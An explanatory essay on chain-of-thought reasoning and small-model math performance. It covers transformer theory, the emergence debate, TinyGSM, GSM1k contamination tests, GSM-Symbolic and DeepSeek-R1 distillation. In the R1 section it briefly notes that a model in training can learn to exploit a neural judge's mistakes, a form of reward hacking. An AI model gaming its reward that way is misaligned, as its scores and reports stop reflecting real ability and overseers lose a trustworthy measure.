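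The same formula can roughly estimate how reliable the PaLM models were at each step. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, PaLM's three scores would correspond to per-step reliability of 45% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 74% for the 62-billion and 87% for the 540-billion. These figures are only an illustration, because real problems vary in length and difficulty.

### Why writing steps adds computing power

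All of these models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel but must wait for the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence before it produces its next token. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so computation that builds on that token can use all the layers again. A ten-layer transformer that writes 100 tokens can therefore carry out up to about 1,000 layers of computation in sequence.

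Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve more problems. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a list gives a series of rearrangements to apply to them. The problem is to decide whether the cups end up in their original order. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve this for lists of every length if it has to answer at once, but it can if it writes one step per rearrangement.

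The impossibility half of the proof rests on the widely believed conjecture that the class NC¹ contains problems that the class TC⁰ does not. Both classes are defined by circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of fixed depth can solve it with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. These gates may take any number of inputs, and they include majority votes. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues showed that their transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ when they answer at once, and the cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹.

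Li and colleagues also proved more generally that a transformer with *T* written steps can do the work of any circuit with *T* gates, because it can compute one gate per step and write down the result. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a similar result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing roughly *t* tokens, plus the output.

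How much power this adds depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little. With about *n* steps, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. With about *n*² steps, it can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), concludes that a chain of thought limited to a fixed number of steps, such as five, can't carry out a search whose length depends on the problem.

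The theory also explains why a row of dots failed when Wei and colleagues tried it in place of reasoning. The dots are known in advance, so a transformer can process them all in parallel, and they add no serial computation.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on four artificial problems, including a version of the cup problem. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time on that problem, no better than guessing among five options. With steps they solved it well, even with few layers. To check whether the steps helped simply by giving the models more information during training, Li and colleagues trained another set of models to predict the intermediate results but didn't let them write the results down and reuse them. These models did better than those trained on answers alone, but much worse than those that could use their written steps, especially when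 they had few layers.

These results have two limits when applied to the models of 2022. First, the proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that training may not find them. (Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.) Second, the theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, while GSM8K problems take at most eight steps. Large transformers have dozens of layers, so depth alone can't explain why PaLM needed to write out its steps.

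The theorems also don't explain why small models failed. They suggest that size was not the barrier, since even a one-layer transformer can in principle square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, if it writes down each result. The small models of 2022 had enough layers to use written steps, but their training had not taught them to write sound steps.

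### Was the ability "emergent"?

Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and conclude that no one could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. Their examples include three-digit addition and subtraction, which GPT-3 could do only from about 13 billion parameters. They also call a technique emergent if it is useless or harmful below a certain model size.

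*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size. If an answer counts only when all *L* of its tokens are right, errors compound across tokens as they do across reasoning steps. Accuracy is then roughly the per-token probability to the power *L*, which stays near zero for a long time and climbs steeply once models are large enough.

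Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. But when they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of questions showed that even the small models were right more often than chance, so they had seemed incapable partly because the tests had too few questions to detect rare successes.

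They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. On tasks where LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly under the second rule, the jump disappeared when they scored the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

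Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers on six tasks where their scores were still close to random. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps improve or let anyone predict the model size at which scores will rise sharply.

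The GSM8K results only weakly support the idea of a sudden jump. With a chain of thought, PaLM scored 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9% at three sizes, each about eight times the one before. These scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against size on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3 jumped from 2.4% to 46.9%, but Wei and colleagues had no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their data can't show whether the change was sudden.

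The scoring rule doesn't explain why writing out steps lowered LaMDA 8B's score but raised LaMDA 137B's, since no rescaling of accuracy could reverse either result. Gradual improvement can still produce this pattern. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a four-step problem if it answers at once, and a probability *p* of getting each step right if it writes them out. Writing the steps helps when *p*⁴ exceeds 0.05, which happens once *p* reaches about 47%. A model family whose reliability rises steadily with size would then do worse with steps up to a certain size and better beyond it. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting was therefore emergent in the sense that only larger models had it, but these data don't show that it appeared suddenly or that no one could have predicted it.

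Some abilities seem to require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task in which each level of difficulty requires a transformer to have a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring rule. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that smoother measures remove some jumps in scores but not all of them. In some experiments, the scores of training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups. An average over such runs would look gradual even if each run changed abruptly.

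### How training lowered the threshold

Written steps had helped a smaller model before anyone reported the threshold. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 did about four times as well on GSM8K after training on worked solutions as after training on answers alone, whereas prompting GPT-3 6.7B to write steps made it do worse. Although the two models differed in other ways, this suggests that the threshold applied to learning from eight examples in a prompt, and that training could lower it.

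On narrower tasks, much smaller models benefited from writing out intermediate steps. Wei, Tay and colleagues cite an experiment that fine-tuned models to write out intermediate results when adding eight-digit numbers. This helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size at which LaMDA began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompts on word problems.

Something similar happened with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. The first results suggested that it harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only from about 68 billion. But it soon worked on an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, which has a different architecture. OpenAI then added training on human feedback, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of much larger models. In 2022, Google included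 worked reasoning in the instruction data for Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, so these models learned to write out steps as part of their general training.

Better pre-training also let smaller models do more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from history to law, DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do clearly better than guessing. Its Chinchilla did so with 70 billion. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla was a smaller model trained on more text. A parameter threshold is therefore valid only for a particular way of training.

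Training on worked solutions makes scores harder to interpret, though. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by matching it to a familiar pattern. A small model that improves after such training may have become better at reasoning in general or only at one type of problem, and a GSM8K score doesn't show which. This matters even more for later small models, including those DeepSeek made by distilling the long reasoning of its R1 model, because they trained on far more worked solutions than Cobbe and colleagues' GPT-3.

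### Where steps still help

By 2024, many models wrote out steps for math problems without being asked. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds of task benefit from this. They searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences that year and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Researchers are probably more likely to publish a comparison when a method works, so the true benefit on those other tasks may be smaller.

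They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 sets of questions, comparing the models' answers when asked to think step by step with their answers when told to respond immediately. Thinking step by step raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on the competition problems of MATH. It made little or no difference on questions about everyday knowledge, language understanding or reading comprehension. Putting worked examples in the prompt hardly changed this pattern.

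On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This pattern is of limited use for deciding in advance when to ask for steps, because the equals sign may appear only after the model has begun to calculate. For questions without any math, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted whether steps would help.

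Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Chain of thought mainly helped with carrying it out, but a model did better still when it wrote the plan in a formal language and passed it to a program that solves such problems exactly. Chain of thought is therefore most useful for the kind of work that conventional software already does well. It also uses more computation than a direct answer, and they point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for instance by letting the model answer several differently worded prompts and combining the results.

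These experiments measure how much writing out steps helps, not how much asking for them helps. In 2022, asking mattered because GPT-3 and PaLM usually answered immediately unless the prompt called for steps. By contrast, Sprague and colleagues had to instruct their models to answer immediately to get a comparison without steps. If a model already writes out its reasoning on math problems, asking it to do so can't add another 67 points on GSM8K, and on most other kinds of question there was little to gain from steps anyway.

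## TinyGSM: a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for one benchmark

The small models of 2022 could not be prompted to reason soundly, but the large models that did reason well could write training data for them. Three research groups published attempts at this in December 2022. *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) lists their GSM8K scores: Magister and colleagues got 21.9% from a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, Shridhar and colleagues got 21.0% from a GPT model with 6 billion, and Ho and colleagues got 6.8% from another GPT model of that size. The top two scores were far above what prompting got from models of about the same size, but barely above the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached in 2021 with solutions written by people, which cost more than solutions written by large models.

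### What the small models lost

Fu and colleagues studied what a small model loses when it specialises. They used Codex, which scores 63.1% on GSM8K when prompted, to generate 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 training questions. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, which left 130,000 examples, and used them to train four sizes of Flan-T5, Google's instruction-tuned T5. At each token, the Flan-T5 models learned to match the probabilities Codex gave to its five most likely choices, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have used only the token Codex generated. Matching these probabilities made training faster but hardly changed the final scores.

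They tested the students on GSM8K, on three other sets of math word problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult tasks such as working out dates and judging causes. The table gives percentages before and after the math training.

| Flan-T5 size | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | BIG-Bench Hard, answers only | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 29.7 | 4.2 → 20.9 | 3.8 → 14.2 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
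| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 13.0 → 38.5 | 10.1 → 23.8 | 6.8 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 23.8 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 39.7 → 35.6 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The 11-billion-parameter student averaged 40.8% over the four math tests, compared with 35.9% for LaMDA, which is twelve times its size. That lead comes entirely from GSM8K and MultiArith, and LaMDA scored higher on the other two tests. The largest student also gained the least from its training and got worse on SVAMP. All four students scored far below their teacher.

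Fu and colleagues argue that the losses come from limited capacity: a large model has room for many abilities, while a small one has to give up its general abilities to become good at one thing. This is probably only part of the explanation. The chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard fell to zero early in training, before most of the improvement in math. Many of those tasks are multiple-choice, so even guessing would score above zero, and a model that scores exactly zero has probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. The training data also contained only math problems, so the experiment can't show how much general ability a student would have kept if other tasks had been mixed in.

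The format of the training data did matter within math. Student models trained on questions alone gradually lost the ability to learn from worked examples in a prompt, while those trained on questions preceded by worked examples could afterwards answer with or without them.

### Twelve million problems for $3,600

*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) targeted the same benchmark with nearly a hundred times as much data. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's cheap general model, to write new problems as well as solutions. Each request contained one question from the GSM8K training set, without its solution, and asked for ten different problems like it, each followed by a Python program that solved it step by step. For some of the data, they asked for the questions first and the programs in a second request. This produced 12.3 million problems, or about 1,600 for each training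 question, for about $3,600.

In one of these problems, Sarah buys 10 trays of food at $50 each and 8 cases of drinks at $20 each for a party. The program stores the four numbers under names such as "tray_cost", multiplies, adds, and returns 660. As in program-of-thoughts prompting, a student model trained on such data answers with a program, and a computer does the arithmetic. Python has no natural way to write an equation with an unknown, and Liu and colleagues found that code did worse than ordinary language on problems that need one.

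About a third of the problems contain irrelevant details, which Liu and colleagues included to make the students harder to distract. They removed problems that were very short or had no numbers, and programs that would not run. They did not check whether the answers were right, because there was no answer key. They could have had GPT-3.5 solve each problem several times and kept only those where its answers agreed, but those were mainly easy problems. An early student with 350 million parameters could already solve more than 87% of them, but only about half of the GSM8K test, so this check would have removed the problems it most needed. GPT-3.5 gets 77.4% on GSM8K when it answers in code. If it did about as well on its own problems, more than a fifth of the solutions in TinyGSM are wrong.

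The students were versions of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. Phi-1.5 solved 44.6% of GSM8K problems by writing code before it was trained on TinyGSM, and 68.2% afterwards. To see how much the result depended on earlier training, Liu and colleagues also trained networks of the same sizes on TinyGSM from scratch. All scores in the table are for a single attempt.

| Parameters | Trained on TinyGSM alone | Pre-trained first |
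|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| 350 million | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.3% | 68.2% |

The smallest network in the middle column was trained only on school problems generated by GPT-3.5, yet it scored within two points of the pair of 175-billion-parameter models that held the record in 2021. Making it ten times larger added only about four points, while pre-training added ten. For this kind of problem, the amount of suitable training data mattered far more than size. The gains from more data were also shrinking. Going from one third of TinyGSM to two thirds raised scores by about 10%, but the last third added very little.

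### How the student passed its teacher

On a single attempt, the 1.3-billion-parameter student was still nine points below GPT-3.5. To close the gap, Liu and colleagues added a verifier, as Cobbe and colleagues had done. The student wrote 48 programs for each question, and a verifier of the same size picked one. Together the two models scored 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's 77.4% but well below the 97.0% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

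The student outperformed the teacher that generated all its training data partly because it could already solve most of the problems it got wrong, given more attempts. When an earlier, weaker version made 32 attempts at each question, at least one was right 94% of the time. Taking a majority vote did not help much, but a good judge could pick out the occasional correct answer.

Liu and colleagues had used the questions in the GSM8K training set only as seeds for GPT-3.5 and saved the human-written answers for the verifier, so the verifier had information that did not come from GPT-3.5. The student attempted each of the roughly 7,500 questions 48 times, and the verifier trained on those attempts. That was enough questions to teach a model to recognise correct solutions, though too few to teach one to solve problems. Using more varied attempts, drawn from three stages of the student's training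 instead of one, raised the final score from 78.9% to 81.5%.

The comparison with the teacher is also uneven, because GPT-3.5 had one attempt and the student had 48. GPT-3.5 would very likely have scored higher than its 77.4% with 48 attempts and its own verifier, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Writing 48 programs with one 1.3-billion-parameter model and scoring them with another also takes about 1.8 times as much computation as writing one solution of the same length with a 70-billion-parameter model. MetaMath and WizardMath, two specialised models with 70 billion parameters, scored 82.3% and 81.6% in one attempt. The two small models together need far less memory than either of these, which matters on a phone or a laptop.

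The size of the verifier mattered more than the size of the model writing the programs, as the GSM8K scores for each combination show.

| Student | With 125M verifier | With 350M verifier | With 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

Cobbe and colleagues had found the reverse with GPT-3, where a large generator and a small verifier made the better pair. The difference may lie in the training data. Cobbe and colleagues trained all their generators and verifiers on the same 7,500 questions. TinyGSM's generators trained on 12.3 million problems, which made even the smallest nearly as good as the largest, while its verifiers still had only the original questions. Liu and colleagues also found a program for which a verifier's final score was right but its token-by-token scores along the way made no sense.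 They took this as a sign that the verifier relied on patterns in the generator's output that might not hold elsewhere.

### New problems written by people

A model trained on 1,600 variations of every training question could do well on GSM8K without being equally good at school math. To check for copied test questions, Liu and colleagues searched TinyGSM's 11 million different questions for 13-word sequences that also appear in the GSM8K test, ignoring numbers. They found only 22 matches, but they point out that this search misses reworded questions. The model also scored 75.6% on SVAMP without further training. This is a good result, but SVAMP's problems are much like GSM8K's and easier.

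A better check is a new test of the same difficulty that no model can have seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, GSM1k, built at the data company Scale AI. The team paid people in the United States to write new problems after looking at three from GSM8K, and banned chatbots. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 cost around $180,000, including the checks, or fifty times as much as the 12.3 million problems in TinyGSM.

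Zhang and colleagues checked that GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

The researchers gave every model five worked examples from GSM8K, then repeated the comparison with a prompt whose examples came from elsewhere. The last two columns give the percentage-point change from GSM8K to GSM1k with each prompt.

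| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 87.4% | 85.4% | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
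| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |

The Phi models lost between two and six points with the standard prompt, while the leading general models lost nothing. A difference of two points could be chance on tests of this length, but nearly every Phi model the team tested fell. The size of the loss depends on the prompt, though. With examples from outside GSM8K, most of it disappeared for Phi-3-mini and nearly half for Phi-2. (Phi-1.5 scores 12 points lower here than in Liu and colleagues' test, where it could answer in code.)

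Zhang and colleagues did not test the models trained on TinyGSM. The most similar model they tested was Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for math using a second model that scored its reasoning steps. It lost about seven points with either prompt. If the TinyGSM pair lost as much, it would score about 74% on new problems and fall behind its teacher, GPT-3.5, which lost only about one point. It would still be far better than a model of its size without this training. Similarly, Phi-2 solved half of the new problems despite its inflated score, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times larger.

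Leaked test questions explain only some of these losses. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost a great deal of accuracy even though it did not assign the questions an especially high probability. The Llemma models lost almost none, even though their published training data included a few GSM8K questions. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by collecting training data that resembles the test, as TinyGSM deliberately did, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the test.

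The large models may have avoided a loss because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models reason well enough that having seen the test makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards better reasoning. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Old problems with new numbers

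For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They then made some versions harder by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, making the answer $24, and a second adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, bringing it down to $18. In a final set, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that sounds relevant but should not change the answer.

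| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.4% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

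Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the steps of similar problems in their training data rather than reason formally. Critics soon disputed the evidence, starting with the drop in scores from the original questions to the new versions.

Desi Ivanova and two colleagues replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the variation that had struck Mirzadeh and colleagues was no larger than one should expect from chance. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question would vary by about four points from one set of 100 questions to the next. Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new questions used bigger numbers than the originals. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template only allowed totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the bigger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's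 accuracy on it by 4.5 points through addition errors, and Llama 3 8B's by less than one point. Phi-3.5-mini's overall drop across the 100 templates was 5.9 points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a problem will solve it every time the names change, so luck should hardly matter. They also tested Gemma 2 9B and found that about 98% of the sums it wrote out for the new questions were correct.

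Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new questions had larger numbers overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Phi-2 was one of the models that still did worse on the new versions when the prompt was reworded. Its drop was no longer significant when it answered in Python, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused much of the drop. The student models in TinyGSM also answered in Python, so larger numbers should have lowered their scores less.

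Neither reply accounts for the difference between small and large models on longer problems. Phi-3.5-mini was 13 points behind GPT-4o with only the numbers changed, 29 points behind with one added clause, and 43 points behind with two. Occasional mistakes compound over a longer solution, so the widening gap does not show that Phi-3.5-mini is only matching patterns. But a small model's GSM8K score can make it look much closer to a large model than it would be on slightly harder problems. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it improved a little on those and got worse on problems with two.

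The irrelevant remarks caused the largest drops. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and gave 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that models do this because a remark in a math problem usually matters. Apple had not released these questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 similar ones. GPT-5.5 judged the remark irrelevant in only 117 of them. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, which could be chance.

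That is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused most of GPT-4o's drop, though 117 questions is a small sample. Ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake in the original test. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies and told that prices were 10% lower last year. It calculated last year's price instead. The researchers also didn't test any model as small as Phi-3.5-mini, so small models may still be easier to distract.

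### GSM8K in 2026

Developers still report GSM8K scores, and in May 2026 Nwadike and colleagues listed GSM8K among the tests routinely used to compare leading models. Its scores no longer separate the best models, because GPT-4 was already within three points of a perfect score in 2023 and some of the remaining questions are faulty. GSM1k will not stay a clean replacement. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

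The test still has some use for ranking smaller models. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, notes that scores on GSM8K and GSM1k rise and fall together, but that an old test may not accurately estimate how well a model does on fresh questions. He proves that if a model may have trained on the test questions, and the evaluator sees only its answers to them, the score is reliable only when a small number of questions make up nearly all of those the model will get in real use. A transit agency's chatbot largely meets this condition, since many passengers will ask what a monthly pass costs, and it doesn't matter whether the model has memorised the answer. A small model trained on many likely questions could do that job well. School math is different because teachers can always write new problems.

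## DeepSeek-R1's small distilled models

The students in TinyGSM learned from short programs that solved school problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation for much harder problems, with solutions thousands of tokens long. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1, a large reasoning model, and then fine-tuned six smaller models on solutions from an intermediate version of it. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on competition math.

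### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and a program with fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

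The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If *r* is the reward for an attempt, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a success has a stronger effect when successes are rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Other parts of the formula limit how far the model can change in one update.

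R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates, each based on 512 attempts. The 77.9% figure comes from a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*; the original reported 71.0%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not shown it examples of self-checking. Checking evidently led to more correct answers, so training reinforced it.

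R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated several solutions to each problem in a large set, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues put the cost of R1-Zero, the training data and R1 at $294,000 in rented computing, not counting the pre-training of V3-Base.

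### Six students

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta. About half of the examples are math problems, with solutions that average 6,094 tokens, and another quarter are programming tasks. Each model went through the set two or three times and received no reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models started from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

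The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over many attempts. For the AIME, it also shows the percentage solved by a majority vote over 64 attempts. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
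| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | not published | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 |
| o1-mini | not published | 63.6 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 student, Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
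| R1 student, Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| V3-Base, fine-tuned on the same examples | 671 billion | 78.1 | – | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

These results are from early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three general models at the top of the table, and newer small models such as VibeThinker-3B, which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, have outperformed the distilled models.

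The distilled models did much better on math than on science. The 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 46 points on the AIME but was slightly behind it on GPQA-Diamond, although the original paper describes it as better "across the board". On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, the smallest model scored only 33.8%, and only the 70-billion-parameter model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Going from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters added 10 points on MATH-500 and 28 on GPQA-Diamond. Small models can learn to reason at length about a math problem, but they can store fewer of the facts that science questions require.

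Part of the students' advantage over GPT-4o came from test-time compute. On 366 competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. If the 7-billion-parameter student writes as much as R1, it does as much arithmetic per problem as a dense 87-billion-parameter model that writes as much as GPT-4o. More attempts would not have closed the gap for GPT-4o, because a vote over 64 of them raised its AIME score by only four points. Separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model writing a long chain of thought can find and correct its earlier mistakes.

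Contamination probably explains little of R1's own score on the 2024 AIME, because R1 also scored 75% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release. Some contamination is possible, since the training text for V3-Base ran to July 2024, after the 2024 exam. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but this doesn't catch paraphrases.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

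R1's distilled models were trained on the output of a far larger model. To test whether a small model could do as well without that help, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates on math, programming and science questions. It then compared the result with the distilled model built on the same base, using tests that included LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

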